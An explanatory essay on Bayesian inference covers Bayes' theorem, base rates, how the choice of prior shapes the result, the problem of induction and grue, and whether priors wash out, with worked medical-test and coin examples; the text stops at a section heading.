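# Bayesian Updating: What It Assumes About Priors and About Which Data Are Encountered

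## How Bayesian inference combines a prior with data

Bayesian inference is a method for revising opinions in light of evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the subject was published posthumously in 1763. Statisticians use it to estimate unknown quantities, and many philosophers treat it as a theory of rational belief. How far the data determine the result depends on what else goes into the calculation and on how the data were obtained, although users often describe the method as letting the data decide.

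Bayesian inference starts from the idea that belief comes in degrees. A traveller may be certain that she has a ticket, fairly confident that the train will run and doubtful that it will be on time. Bayesians represent each degree of belief by a number from 0 to 1 and hold that these numbers should obey the laws of probability. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, for example, their probabilities should add up to 1. One defence of this requirement appeals to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an agent who gives a proposition probability 0.75 and its negation 0.30. If she buys bets at prices that match her beliefs, she pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. She spends $105 and gets back $100, whatever happens. A weakness of this argument is that a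 person who hates gambling may hold a strong belief and still refuse the bet. Other defences of the requirement appeal to accuracy instead of money.

### Bayes' theorem and conditionalization

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The conditional probability of H given E is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability that E is true:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

This needs P(E) to be greater than zero. By the same definition, P(E | H) = P(H and E) / P(H), so P(H and E) equals P(E | H) × P(H). Putting that product into the first formula gives Bayes' theorem:

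P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability an agent gives to the hypothesis before taking the evidence E into account. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability she gives it afterwards. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The denominator, P(E), is the average of the likelihoods under H and not-H, weighted by their prior probabilities: P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H).

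The likelihood differs from the posterior, though the two are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with mortality figures for the United States in 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were aged 75 or over, which is the probability of being old given death, but only about 8.2% of people aged 75 or over died, which is the probability of death given being old.

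The theorem has a second form, in odds. The odds of H are P(H) / P(not-H), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Writing out Bayes' theorem once for H and once for not-H, and dividing one by the other, removes P(E):

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. In this form the prior and the data sit in separate terms.

The arithmetic so far concerns probabilities held at one time and is undisputed. Conditionalization adds a claim about how beliefs should change. An agent who learns exactly E should set her new probability for H equal to her old probability for H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the procedure into steps. The agent sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to 1. If she thought one surviving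 possibility was twice as probable as another, she still does, because E is true in both and gives her no reason to change their ratio. Much of what she believes after an update therefore consists of ratios she held before it.

### One test result, two posteriors

Suppose a medical test comes out positive for 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and 5% of people without it. If a patient tests positive, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18.

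If 1% of people like this patient have the disease, a doctor may start from a prior of 1%. Among 10,000 such people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 495 also test positive. So 90 of the 585 people who test positive have the disease, and the posterior is about 15%. If the patient instead comes from a group in which 10% have the disease, 10,000 such people include 900 true positives and 450 false ones, and the posterior is about 67%. In both cases a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 18, from 1 to 99 up to 2 to 11 in the first group and from 1 to 9 up to 2 to 1 in the second.

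Both doctors have read the same strip correctly and followed the rule, yet one should think the patient is probably healthy and the other should think she is probably ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives a similar example, in which 3% of a population uses a drug and a test is right for 95% of users and 90% of non-users. Someone who tests positive has a 22.7% probability of being a user. A result can multiply the odds of a hypothesis many times over and still leave it improbable. The entry uses the example to explain the base-rate fallacy, in which people mistake the support a result adds to a hypothesis for the total support the hypothesis now has.

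Some statisticians conclude that scientists should report only the likelihood ratio, here the factor of 18. On this view, which philosophers call likelihoodism, the ratio contains all the evidence the data provide about two hypotheses. The biostatistician Richard Royall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayes' theorem, objects to using priors because they are generally unknown or personal, whereas people with different priors can still agree on likelihoods. Reporting only the ratio is reasonable when writing up an experiment, but a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know whether the patient is ill, and she can't determine that from the ratio alone.

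### What goes into the calculation

The example used four inputs, and a result on a strip of paper supplied only part of one of them.

The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which the agent assigns nonzero probability. In this example it has two members, disease and no disease. If the doctor assigns zero probability to a third hypothesis, such as that the laboratory swapped two samples, conditionalizing on any result will leave that probability at zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

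The prior distributes probability over that space. In the example, it came from a count of earlier patients, which depended on a judgement about which patients were similar to this one. Many hypotheses have no such count. Hájek and Hartmann remark in *Bayesian Epistemology* that orthodox Bayesianism combines a "striking permissiveness" about an agent's initial probabilities with "considerable rigidity" about how she updates them. People have long searched for a prior that assumes nothing.

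The likelihoods, 90% and 5%, are sometimes objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the case when a hypothesis entails the data outright, or when there is a known chance or frequency with which such data occur if the hypothesis is true. Any disagreement about what the result means is then a disagreement about the prior. But hypotheses that fix a definite probability for the data are fairly rare. Even the 90% comes from a trial on particular patients, and the doctor has to assume that her patient resembles them.

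The last input is a statement of what the agent learned. Conditionalization applies to all the evidence she received, so "the test was positive" is the right input only if she learned nothing else that bears on the disease. The evidence may also be uncertain. Suppose the line on the test strip is faint and the doctor ends up 80% sure that it is there. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which averages the posteriors for a positive and a negative result, weighted by her confidence in each. Starting from the 1% prior, the posterior is 0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 12%. Jeffrey's rule takes as given the 80% confidence she formed by looking at the strip.

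### Before the result arrives

The doctor can work out her possible posteriors before the test. To do so, she needs an evidence partition, which is a set of possible observations of which exactly one is true in every possible case. "Positive" and "negative" form a partition if the test always gives a result. If the machine sometimes fails, she has to add "no result" to the set.

Her expected posterior is the average of her possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability she now gives to the observation that would produce it. It always equals her prior. The proof takes one line, because the two terms are just the two ways in which H can be true:

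P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H)

| Prior | Chance of a positive result | Posterior if positive | Posterior if negative | Expected posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 15.4% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 66.7% | 1.2% | 10% |

With the lower prior, a small fall in the doctor's probability is very likely and a large rise is unlikely, and the two cancel on average. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, show the same balance partway through an inquiry. An analyst gives equal probability to two models, one in which success and failure are equally probable and one in which every success rate is equally probable beforehand. After five successes in a row, the second model has probability 16/19, or about 0.84. A sixth success, which now has probability of about 0.80, would raise that figure to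 about 0.90. A failure, with probability of about 0.20, would lower it to about 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible results average exactly 16/19. A run of confirming results therefore gives the analyst no reason to expect the model's probability to rise further on average, because any such reason should already be reflected in the current probability.

Metodiev and colleagues argue that only Bayes' rule satisfies the equality, but their theorem needs more than the equality as stated here. An agent who ignored every result would also satisfy it, because her posterior would always equal her prior. The theorem requires the equality to hold within every subset of outcomes, with beliefs about each subset already updated by Bayes' rule. Metodiev and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is among their assumptions.

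The agent also calculates this expectation from her own prior, so it does not guarantee what will actually happen. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die would show a five one time in five instead of one in six. If the die is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that it shows another number, in which case Alice, updating correctly, lowers her probability that it is loaded to about 9.6%. A five would raise it to about 11.8%. Her average posterior after one roll of a loaded die is slightly more than 10%, so she moves towards the truth on average, but a single roll will probably move her away from it.

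The equality does rule out a foreseeable change of mind. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst applies this to politics. He imagines Nathan, who has no political opinions but is about to acquire some. Nathan is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. He treats the questions as unrelated, so he is also 50% confident that the two claims are either both true or both false. But he knows how people around him sort themselves politically, so he gives at least a 40% chance to becoming a Republican who is at least 70% confident that both claims are true, and at least a 40% chance to becoming a Democrat who is at least 70% confident that both are false. His expected posterior for "both or neither" is therefore at least 56%, above his current 50%. Dorst takes this to show that standard Bayesian models cannot account for this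 kind of polarization. He would rather loosen the models, by letting people be unsure which opinions are rational, than call everyone in Nathan's position irrational.

The proof of the equality relies on the partition. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) lists three assumptions behind the usual argument for conditionalization: the agent becomes certain of what she learns, what she learns is true, and it comes from a partition she could have specified in advance. Under such assumptions, Greaves and Wallace (2006) argue in *Justifying conditionalisation* that conditionalizing maximizes expected epistemic utility, which is roughly the accuracy an agent can expect according to her prior. The third assumption is strong because, as Schoenfield (2017) points out in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, nothing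 guarantees that the propositions an agent might learn form a partition. For example, she may learn only that it rained, or she may learn that it rained and the street flooded. Both propositions can be true at once, so they can't belong to the same partition.

### The scout

The flinging metaphor fits an attractive ideal, in which a good believer adds nothing of her own to the evidence. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, an essay largely about how far to trust nature, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this ideal through the "scout", who wants to see things as they are and not as she wishes they were. In forming beliefs, Carlsmith writes, the scout tries "fully and only and entirely, to receive the world". The smallest push towards a desired answer would corrupt the process, so she must be guided only by the evidence and may not dismiss a hypothesis because it would be too horrible.

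Carlsmith describes the Bayesian as committed to giving a non-zero probability to every hypothesis logically compatible with the evidence, which is why the scout has to keep even dreadful possibilities open. Hájek and Hartmann call such a prior regular, and favor it because ruling out a genuine possibility in advance means pretending to have better evidence than one does. Bayesians disagree about whether rationality requires regularity. Even if it does, the requirement barely narrows the choice of prior, since 1% and 10% are both above zero.

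Carlsmith uses the example of a murder with a million possible culprits. With no other information, a detective should give each of them a one-in-a-million chance of being guilty. She needs a great deal of evidence to suspect one man in particular, since even odds would take a likelihood ratio of about a million. Carlsmith grants that many questions have no natural set of hypotheses or natural prior over them, but he hopes that arguments from priors will "quickly become irrelevant" once evidence comes in. For example, most people are not called Joe, but you can believe Carlsmith when he says he is. People who are not called Joe hardly ever introduce themselves as Joe, so the likelihood ratio is enormous. The medical test had a ratio of only 18, so whether the patient was probably ill still depended on the prior.

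The scout's discipline therefore concerns her motives. It keeps her wishes out of the calculation but allows any prior that she did not choose because it was comforting.

### What "data-driven" can mean

People who call Bayesian updating data-driven may have any of four claims in mind, and the claims do not stand or fall together.

The four inputs to a Bayesian calculation include more than data. Without the prior, data do not even determine the direction of an update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that after a hundred black ravens, the probability that the next raven will be black rises under some coherent priors and falls under others.

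A more careful claim is that the prior affects the result but eventually stops mattering. It clearly matters after one positive test. If the test's errors are independent, a second positive result would bring the two doctors' estimates closer together, to about 77% and 97%, and under some conditions further evidence keeps narrowing such gaps.

Others mean that the agent doesn't choose which data arrive, which is how standard models are built. In a reply to a reader of his essay, Dorst called these models in a sense "passive": "whatever information comes in, you condition on it". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic utility notes that "we don't simply receive evidence passively"; a scientist picks an experiment and a detective picks a suspect to interview, and each choice determines the partition from which the evidence will come.

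Contrary to the remaining claim, the posterior depends on how the data were selected. Suppose that a clinic tests each patient three times and reports a positive result if at least one test is positive. If errors are independent, 99.9% of ill patients and about 14% of healthy ones will receive a positive report. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 7, and the posterior from a 1% prior falls from 15% to under 7%, even though the patient sees the same report. Whether someone chose her data is also a separate question from whether the data are slanted. A pollster who surveys a random sample has chosen her data without slanting them, while a reader who takes whatever a newspaper prints has chosen very little and may still receive a slanted selection.

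One argument against the ideal of pure reception is that agents choose what to look at. An agent can update only on what she observes, which depends on earlier decisions, her own or other people's, about where to look and what to ask. So even if she follows her evidence perfectly, her posterior beliefs depend partly on those decisions.

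## What a prior assumes and why no prior is empty

If some prior were neutral, an agent could start from it and credit everything in her posterior to the data. The oldest candidate is an even spread of probability. Someone who knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors gives each door a probability of 1/3, and no other answer seems better. This answer follows from the principle of indifference, by which alternatives have equal probability if an agent knows of no reason to favor one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes coined the name but did not like the principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*.

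### Even over lengths or even over volumes

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the trouble with a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm long. If you know nothing else, how probable is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm? Spreading your probability evenly over the possible lengths gives 1/2. But the cubes with sides of at most 1 cm are the same cubes whose faces have an area of at most 1 square cm, out of a range from 0 to 4, so an even spread over areas gives 1/4. They are also the cubes with a volume of at most 1 cubic cm, out of a range from 0 to 8, so an even spread over volumes gives 1/8.

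The difference carries over into the posterior. Suppose a gauge sorts cubes into small (up to 1 cm) and large, and a reading of "small" is seven times as probable for a small cube as for a large one. If two people both claimed ignorance at the start and both update correctly on that reading, the one who started from lengths assigns a probability of 7/8 to the cube being small, and the one who started from volumes assigns 1/2.

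The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring the same probabilities in any two problems where the agent has the same knowledge. If the problem does not mention a scale, for example, the answer should be the same in inches as in centimeters. For lengths, this makes ranges with the same ratio between their endpoints equally probable, so a side of 1 to 2 cm is as probable as a side of 2 to 4 cm. The corresponding areas, 1 to 4 and 4 to 16 square cm, also have equal ratios, so lengths and areas no longer conflict. The method fails for the cube factory because its range starts at zero. Infinitely many intervals (1 to 2 cm, 1/2 to 1 cm, 1/4 to 1/2 cm and so on) would need the same probability, and those probabilities could not add up to 1. Even where the method works, the agent has to judge that scale is irrelevant, and someone who knows how factories make cubes might disagree.

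The philosopher Roger White defends the principle differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the agent can't really lack reasons in both cases, so at least one of the judgements of ignorance that produce the conflict must be mistaken. He may be right, but the agent needs to know something about cubes to find out which judgement is mistaken.

### Two even priors for a coin

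The same problem matters more with a coin of unknown bias, because the choice of prior determines whether the agent learns anything.

Suppose an agent tries to assume nothing about a coin by giving the same probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails in ten tosses. After nine heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, and they are still equally probable. The probability of heads on the tenth toss is therefore 1/2, just as it was on the first, and more tosses would not change this. Neth (2026) makes the same point in *Gruesome predictions* with emeralds that may be green or blue. Under this prior, after 99 green emeralds the hundredth still has an even chance of being blue. He traces the observation to George Boole in 1854. An agent with this prior treats the tosses exactly as she would treat tosses of a coin she knew to be fair, so she has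 ruled out learning from the coin.

Suppose instead that she spreads her probability evenly over the coin's bias, the chance x that it lands heads on any toss. The probability of n heads in a row is then the average of xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1/(n+1), and the probability of n+1 heads in a row is 1/(n+2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of another head after n heads:

P(heads next | n heads in a row) = (n+1) / (n+2)

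This is the rule of succession of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After ten heads it gives 11/12, and after a hundred it gives 101/102.

Henderson reports in *The Problem of Induction* that Bayes liked this prior because, before any data, it makes every possible number of heads equally probable. In ten tosses the number of heads can be anything from 0 to 10, so each total gets a probability of 1/11. Only one sequence has ten heads, so it gets the whole 1/11, while the 252 sequences with five heads split 1/11 equally. Ten heads in a row is therefore 252 times as probable as any particular sequence with five heads, so a prior that makes all totals equally probable cannot also make all sequences equally probable.

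Physicists face a similar choice when they distribute particles among states. If two particles can each be in either of two states, one can give equal probability to the four arrangements of labelled particles, or to the three possible counts of particles in the first state. Nobody could have worked out from ignorance alone which division fits real particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the statistics that result from the second division, and no known particles follow those that result from the first.

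The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found a formula with a dial for how quickly an agent learns. For a coin that has landed heads h times in s tosses, it gives

P(heads next) = (h + λ/2) / (s + λ)

where λ is a positive number. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. With λ at 100, ten heads in a row raise the probability of another head only to 60/110, or about 55%, and as λ grows without limit the answer returns to 1/2. The agent has to choose λ before the ten tosses can tell her anything. She could put a prior over λ and let many coins inform it, but then she has to choose that prior.

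A prior can also determine whether the same data raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged. In *Inductive Bias*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers someone who draws three red balls from an urn. If she knew that the urn started with five red and five white balls, the probability that the next ball is red falls to 2/7. If she initially considered every proportion of red balls equally likely, the probability rises to 4/5. If she believed that a monkey had filled the urn, picking red each time with probability 1/4 independently of the other balls, the probability stays at 1/4.

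### Hume, Goodman and the choice of a pattern

An agent who expects observed cases to resemble unobserved ones has therefore already put that expectation into her prior. The philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion in 1739 without formulas. He asked what could justify the belief that nature will continue as before. Pure reasoning cannot, because we can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf of bread will poison us. Experience cannot either, because any argument from past experience to the future assumes that the future will be like the past. Henderson suggests that Bayesian calculations don't escape this dilemma but do show that the assumption enters through the prior.

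The missing assumption has to be more definite than "the future will resemble the past", as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955. He called an object "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. Someone who expects the pattern to continue could therefore expect emeralds first examined later to be green, or to be grue, which would make them blue.

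Neth works this out arithmetically for two emeralds. An emerald is grue if it comes first and is green or comes second and is blue, so the sequence green-blue consists of two grue emeralds. An emerald is "bleen" if it comes first and is blue or comes second and is green.

| Even spread over | Green-green | Green-blue | Blue-green | Blue-blue | Second is green, given that the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
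| Sequences | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three priors are uniform over something, and each gives the first emerald an even chance of being green. But after one green emerald is observed, the probability that another is green rises under one prior, falls under another, and stays the same under the third.

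One reason to reject the grue prior is that the order of observations should not matter. Bayesians call a prior exchangeable if rearranging the observations never changes their probability. With three emeralds, a prior that spreads probability evenly over the number of grue ones gives 1/4 to green-blue-blue and only 1/12 to blue-blue-green, so it is not exchangeable. But Neth points out that a person who thinks in terms of grue could require exchangeability for grue and bleen instead, and would then reject the ordinary inductive prior. One can answer that we sample emeralds at random and that their color does not depend on when we look at them. This is a good answer, but it relies on beliefs about emeralds and how we sample them.

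An agent with an exchangeable prior also cannot learn patterns in the order of her observations. If observed emeralds had always alternated between green and blue, most people would soon expect the alternation to continue. This agent would consider only the total of each color, so she would never learn the alternation, however long it lasted.

### How small a prior can induction start from?

Yudkowsky has argued that an empirical reasoner needs only one modest assumption about the world, that the hypothesis "induction works" does not have a super-exponentially tiny prior probability. The reasoner can then, he argues, learn the rest from ordered experience.

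Suppose an agent sees a sequence of bits, each 0 or 1, and is almost sure that a fair coin produces them. She gives a prior of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰, to a rule that fixes every bit. Each bit that agrees with the rule has probability 1 under the rule and 1/2 under the coin, so it doubles the odds of the rule. After 100 such bits, the odds are even. After 110, they are 1,024 to 1 in the rule's favor. Since n such bits can offset a prior of 2⁻ⁿ, only an extremely small prior would prevent her from coming to favor the rule in practice. With a prior of 2 to the power of minus 2¹⁰⁰, for example, she would need 2¹⁰⁰ bits.

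All this assumes that the rival is a fair coin. A grue-like rule that fixes the same first 100 bits as the straightforward rule, and the opposite bits after that, gains on the coin exactly as fast over those 100 bits. The likelihood ratio between the two rules stays at 1, so the data don't change their relative probability. If the agent gave the grue-like rule a prior of 2⁻⁹⁰, which is 1,024 times the straightforward rule's prior, she still thinks it 1,024 times as probable after 100 bits, and she expects the pattern to break on the next one. She has not made a mistake so far, unlike the anti-inductive reasoner Yudkowsky considers, who expects each regularity to fail next time and, as he rightly says, does badly on any ordered sequence.

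The next bit will refute this rival, but others break with the pattern later. Suppose an agent gives 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to "all ravens are black" and divides the rest among the hypotheses that the first non-black raven will be number 1, 2, 3 and so on. She can't divide it evenly, because infinitely many equal shares can't add up to 1. If the shares halve each time, at roughly 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the rivals that survive 100 black ravens have a combined prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the odds are even, as in Yudkowsky's case. But if the shares shrink more slowly, with about 1/(n(n+1)) for raven number n, the rivals that survive n black ravens have a combined prior of about 1/(n+1), and she needs around 10³⁰ black ravens to reach even odds.

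Both cases have the same prior for the general law and the same observations. Yudkowsky's condition ensures that a true regularity eventually prevails over its rivals, if the rivals' shares add up as they do here. It does not guarantee that this happens within anyone's lifetime, since that depends on how much probability the agent gave to exceptions nobody has yet had a chance to see.

Yudkowsky accepts that the rules of updating do not solve the problem of induction by themselves. He trusts induction partly because it has worked, which he knows is circular. He objects to ending a chain of questions by declaring an assumption off limits, but not to examining the assumption with the best methods one has, even though those methods include it. To show that not every circular argument is acceptable, he imagines a sheet of paper which says that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has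 a mass of 20 grams. Nobody can plausibly explain how trusting that sheet would lead to true beliefs. There is a plausible explanation for induction, because natural selection would have removed creatures whose expectations were useless.

This is a fair answer to someone who says that an inductive reasoner is as dogmatic as a believer who cites scripture to prove scripture. The inductive reasoner's assumption could fail by her own standards, and she would notice. But this answer would not persuade a person who thinks in terms of grue. Grue-like expectations have served that person's ancestors as well as ordinary ones served everyone else's, because both have fit everything observed so far, so natural selection could not have favored either one. Yudkowsky does not claim that the answer would persuade such a person, and he doubts that any argument could persuade a mind that starts with nothing.

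### Zero priors and hypotheses nobody has listed

Data cannot raise a probability that starts at zero, and a prior that seems to leave every possibility open may contain many zeros. Laplace's prior, which spreads probability evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, assigns zero to each exact value, including a bias of 1, which describes a coin that always lands heads. After a million heads in a row, an agent with this prior assigns a probability of about 0.999999 to another head but still assigns zero to "this coin always lands heads". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same defect in Carnap's system, in which no finite amount of evidence supports a law with infinitely many instances.

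She can fix this by setting aside some probability for the exact hypothesis. If she gives 1% to "always heads" and spreads the other 99% evenly, the odds of "always heads" after n heads are (n+1)/99, so they are even after 98 heads. But she can do this only if someone has thought of that hypothesis.

The statistician George Barnard pressed this difficulty in a debate with Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of personal probabilities. The transcript, published in a 1962 book, appears in *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Barnard said that probabilities must add up to 1 over all the possibilities, but that we can never list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else" and give it a small probability. Barnard asked what the probability of heads is, given "something else". Nobody knows, so "something else" has no likelihood.

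A posterior can depend heavily on how probable the data are under hypotheses the agent has not specified. Suppose a penny lands heads ten times in a row, and the agent's priors are 94% for a fair penny, 1% for a two-headed one and 5% for something else. If ten heads are impossible under "something else", the posterior for a two-headed penny is about 92%. If they are certain under it, the posterior is about 16%. Only the comparison between the two specified hypotheses is unaffected, with a two-headed penny about 11 times as probable as a fair one in either case.

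Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian in the debate, said that a posterior is conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true, and that if someone proposes a brilliant new hypothesis, it can be added. Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis's prior would then be zero one day and positive the next. Lindley answered that he had kept a little probability in reserve, and Barnard added that the reserve could be anything up to 1. Egon Pearson suggested that Bayesians know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer. His complaint is fair, because a doctor or an engineer who acts on a posterior acts as if the list of hypotheses were complete.

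### Adding hypotheses after seeing the data

In practice people do add hypotheses late, and the dispute is about how much credit a newcomer should get for fitting data that its inventor had already seen. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight argues that waiting for the data is often the only practical way to find the right categories. His example is whether aliens have visited Earth. He starts with even odds and finds the evidence, which consists of many strange reports and no clear photograph, about equally surprising either way. The posterior is 50%, which he considers absurd. He then divides the possibilities further:

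| Hypothesis | Prior | Could explain the evidence? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people rarely imagine evidence for them | 41% | No | 0% |
| No aliens, and people often imagine evidence for them | 9% | Yes | 90% |
| Aliens who leave obvious traces | 49% | No | 0% |
| Aliens who allow only blurry pictures | 1% | Yes | 10% |

The prior for aliens is still 50% in total, but the posterior is 10%. The mistake was in the original likelihoods. Scenarios that would produce such evidence made up only one-fiftieth of the probability he gave to aliens, but nearly a fifth of the probability he gave to no aliens. He would not have thought of the distinction without seeing the reports, so he recommends choosing the categories after seeing the evidence and then asking how probable they would have seemed beforehand.

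A reader objected that a prior chosen this way depends on the data, so the agent loses the guarantees that make Bayesian reasoning attractive, and that the method favors whichever model she happened to build. He suggested using part of the data to choose the categories and the rest to test them. Dynomight replied that he had not meant to endorse counting the data twice. The reader's worry is still reasonable, because dynomight's answer depends on the 9% and 1% figures. It is hard to say honestly what one would have thought of an idea before having it.

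The pharmacologist Michael Lew gives a good test case in a comment on the Barnard transcript. A coin produces the sequence HHTHTTTHHT, and someone proposes that this exact sequence was bound to happen. Under this hypothesis the data have a probability of 1, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. If an agent is impressed by the fit and gives the hypothesis a prior of 1%, it ends up about ten times as probable as the fair coin. But before the tosses she had no more reason to single out this sequence than any of the other 1,023. If she had divided the 1% equally among all of them, each would have started with about one in 100,000, and the one that matched the tosses would now have a probability of 1%.

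A late hypothesis can safely receive credit for old data if the agent can work out the prior it would have had. In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025), the philosopher Hanti Lin cites a rule of this kind from Savage and the probabilist Bruno de Finetti. Under this rule, an agent who meets a new theory should reassign probabilities as if she had included it from the start and conditionalized ever since. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a formal system in which a new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all. But *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that an agent who follows their proposal may no longer be guaranteed to converge on the true hypothesis, because an endless supply of false hypotheses, each fitted to past data, can keep her from settling on it. The paper's remedy is stricter than the rule of de Finetti and Savage. A new hypothesis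 gets no advantage from data that came before it and can gain probability only from later observations.

### Three views of what a prior should be

Philosophers disagree about what follows from the fact that no prior is empty. Subjective Bayesians, among them de Finetti and Savage, accept any coherent prior, which at a minimum means one that obeys the laws of probability. Critics usually object that this permits too much, including priors under which an agent never generalizes from experience. One reply is that shared evidence will tend to make people's beliefs more similar. Another, which Colin Howson defended, compares Bayesian reasoning with deductive logic. A logician checks whether conclusions follow from premises but does not supply the premises, and Howson regards a prior as a premise. His view fits the coin and emerald examples well, but it means that a subjective Bayesian can't tell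 the person who expects grue emeralds that she is being unreasonable.

Objective Bayesians also hold that a prior should be free of bias. They usually spell this out with the principle of indifference or with Jaynes's more general rule of maximum entropy, which selects the most evenly spread distribution consistent with what the agent knows. They must then say which possibilities to spread probability over. James Hawthorne and three colleagues tried to show that subjective Bayesians are already committed to indifference by deriving it from the Principal Principle, roughly the rule that someone who knows the chance of an event should believe in it to that degree. The blog post *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) is a rebuttal of their argument.

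Keynes raised another doubt about indifference by comparing an urn that holds five white balls and five black with one that holds ten white and black balls in unknown proportions. Indifference gives a probability of 1/2 to drawing white from either, although we know far more about the first. Some Bayesians would represent our ignorance of the second urn by the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. The philosopher of science John D. Norton goes further and argues that we are entitled to probabilities only when background facts warrant them, and that precise numbers without such facts are spurious. Starting with the whole range avoids presenting ignorance as knowledge, but a person who updates every prior in it may learn very little, since the range includes priors that hardly respond to data.

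Lin defends a third approach that he calls forward-looking. He asks what posteriors an agent ought to be able to reach, then works backwards to the priors that allow them. His main example is a scientist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. She assumes that if there are exceptions, one would eventually turn up. Lin applies to her case a norm of Open-Mindedness that the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970. It requires that, for each of the two answers, there be some possible evidence that would raise its probability above 1/2.

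Lin argues that a ban on zero priors would not achieve the same thing. If probabilities are ordinary numbers, the ban is too strict, because it rules out spreading probability evenly over a coin's possible biases. If they can also be infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, the ban is too weak. A scientist could give "all ravens are black" an infinitesimal prior, and no finite number of black ravens would raise it to an ordinary positive number. Laplace's prior also fails the test of Open-Mindedness when applied to the ravens, because it leaves the probability of the general law at zero forever.

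Lin also proposes a stronger norm, on which the scientist's probability for the true answer should approach 1 as the evidence grows. This can be demanding, as when a scientist fits a curve to noisy data without assuming its shape, using step functions with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. Lin cites a theorem by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about priors that cover all of these models. To be sure of closing in on the true curve, an agent must give the models probabilities that fall even faster than 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on as the number of steps grows. Lin sees this as a justification of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories, and argues that neither coherence nor an even spread would provide one.

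Lin answers several objections. The first is that a norm on posteriors may seem to have no role if conditionalization already fixes the posterior. Lin replies that real inquirers do not start with a complete set of probabilities, so they can consult such norms while forming their priors. Others object that an agent with a bad prior cannot change it without new evidence, because that would violate conditionalization. Lin says this would count against almost every proposed norm on priors, and that conditionalization describes an ideal, not what to do after falling short of it. Another complaint is that we are all dead in the long run. Lin answers that imagining a huge body of evidence is a thought experiment. Someone who has seen an enormous number of ravens, all black, should be confident that all ravens are black, and since conditionalization links that imagined case to the present one, this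 judgement limits the priors she can hold now. Finally, some find it messy that different problems call for different standards of convergence. Lin proposes a single policy of aiming for the highest standard achievable in each problem.

The reply about the long run shows why a prior has consequences today, but it leaves a wide choice of priors. An agent who gives "all ravens are black" a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ satisfies both of Lin's norms for the raven problem whether the prior probabilities of the rival hypotheses shrink quickly or slowly from one to the next. She reaches even odds after about 100 black ravens if they shrink quickly, but needs about 10³⁰ if they shrink slowly.

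## When more data removes the influence of the prior

Subjective Bayesians usually defend their tolerance of different priors by saying that priors "wash out", meaning that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Belot's *Objectivity and Bias* describes the idea behind this defense, which is that a starting point is acceptable as long as it doesn't keep an inquirer from the truth once she has enough evidence of the right sort. Several theorems support the defense, under stricter conditions than the phrase "wash out" suggests.

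### One coin, three priors

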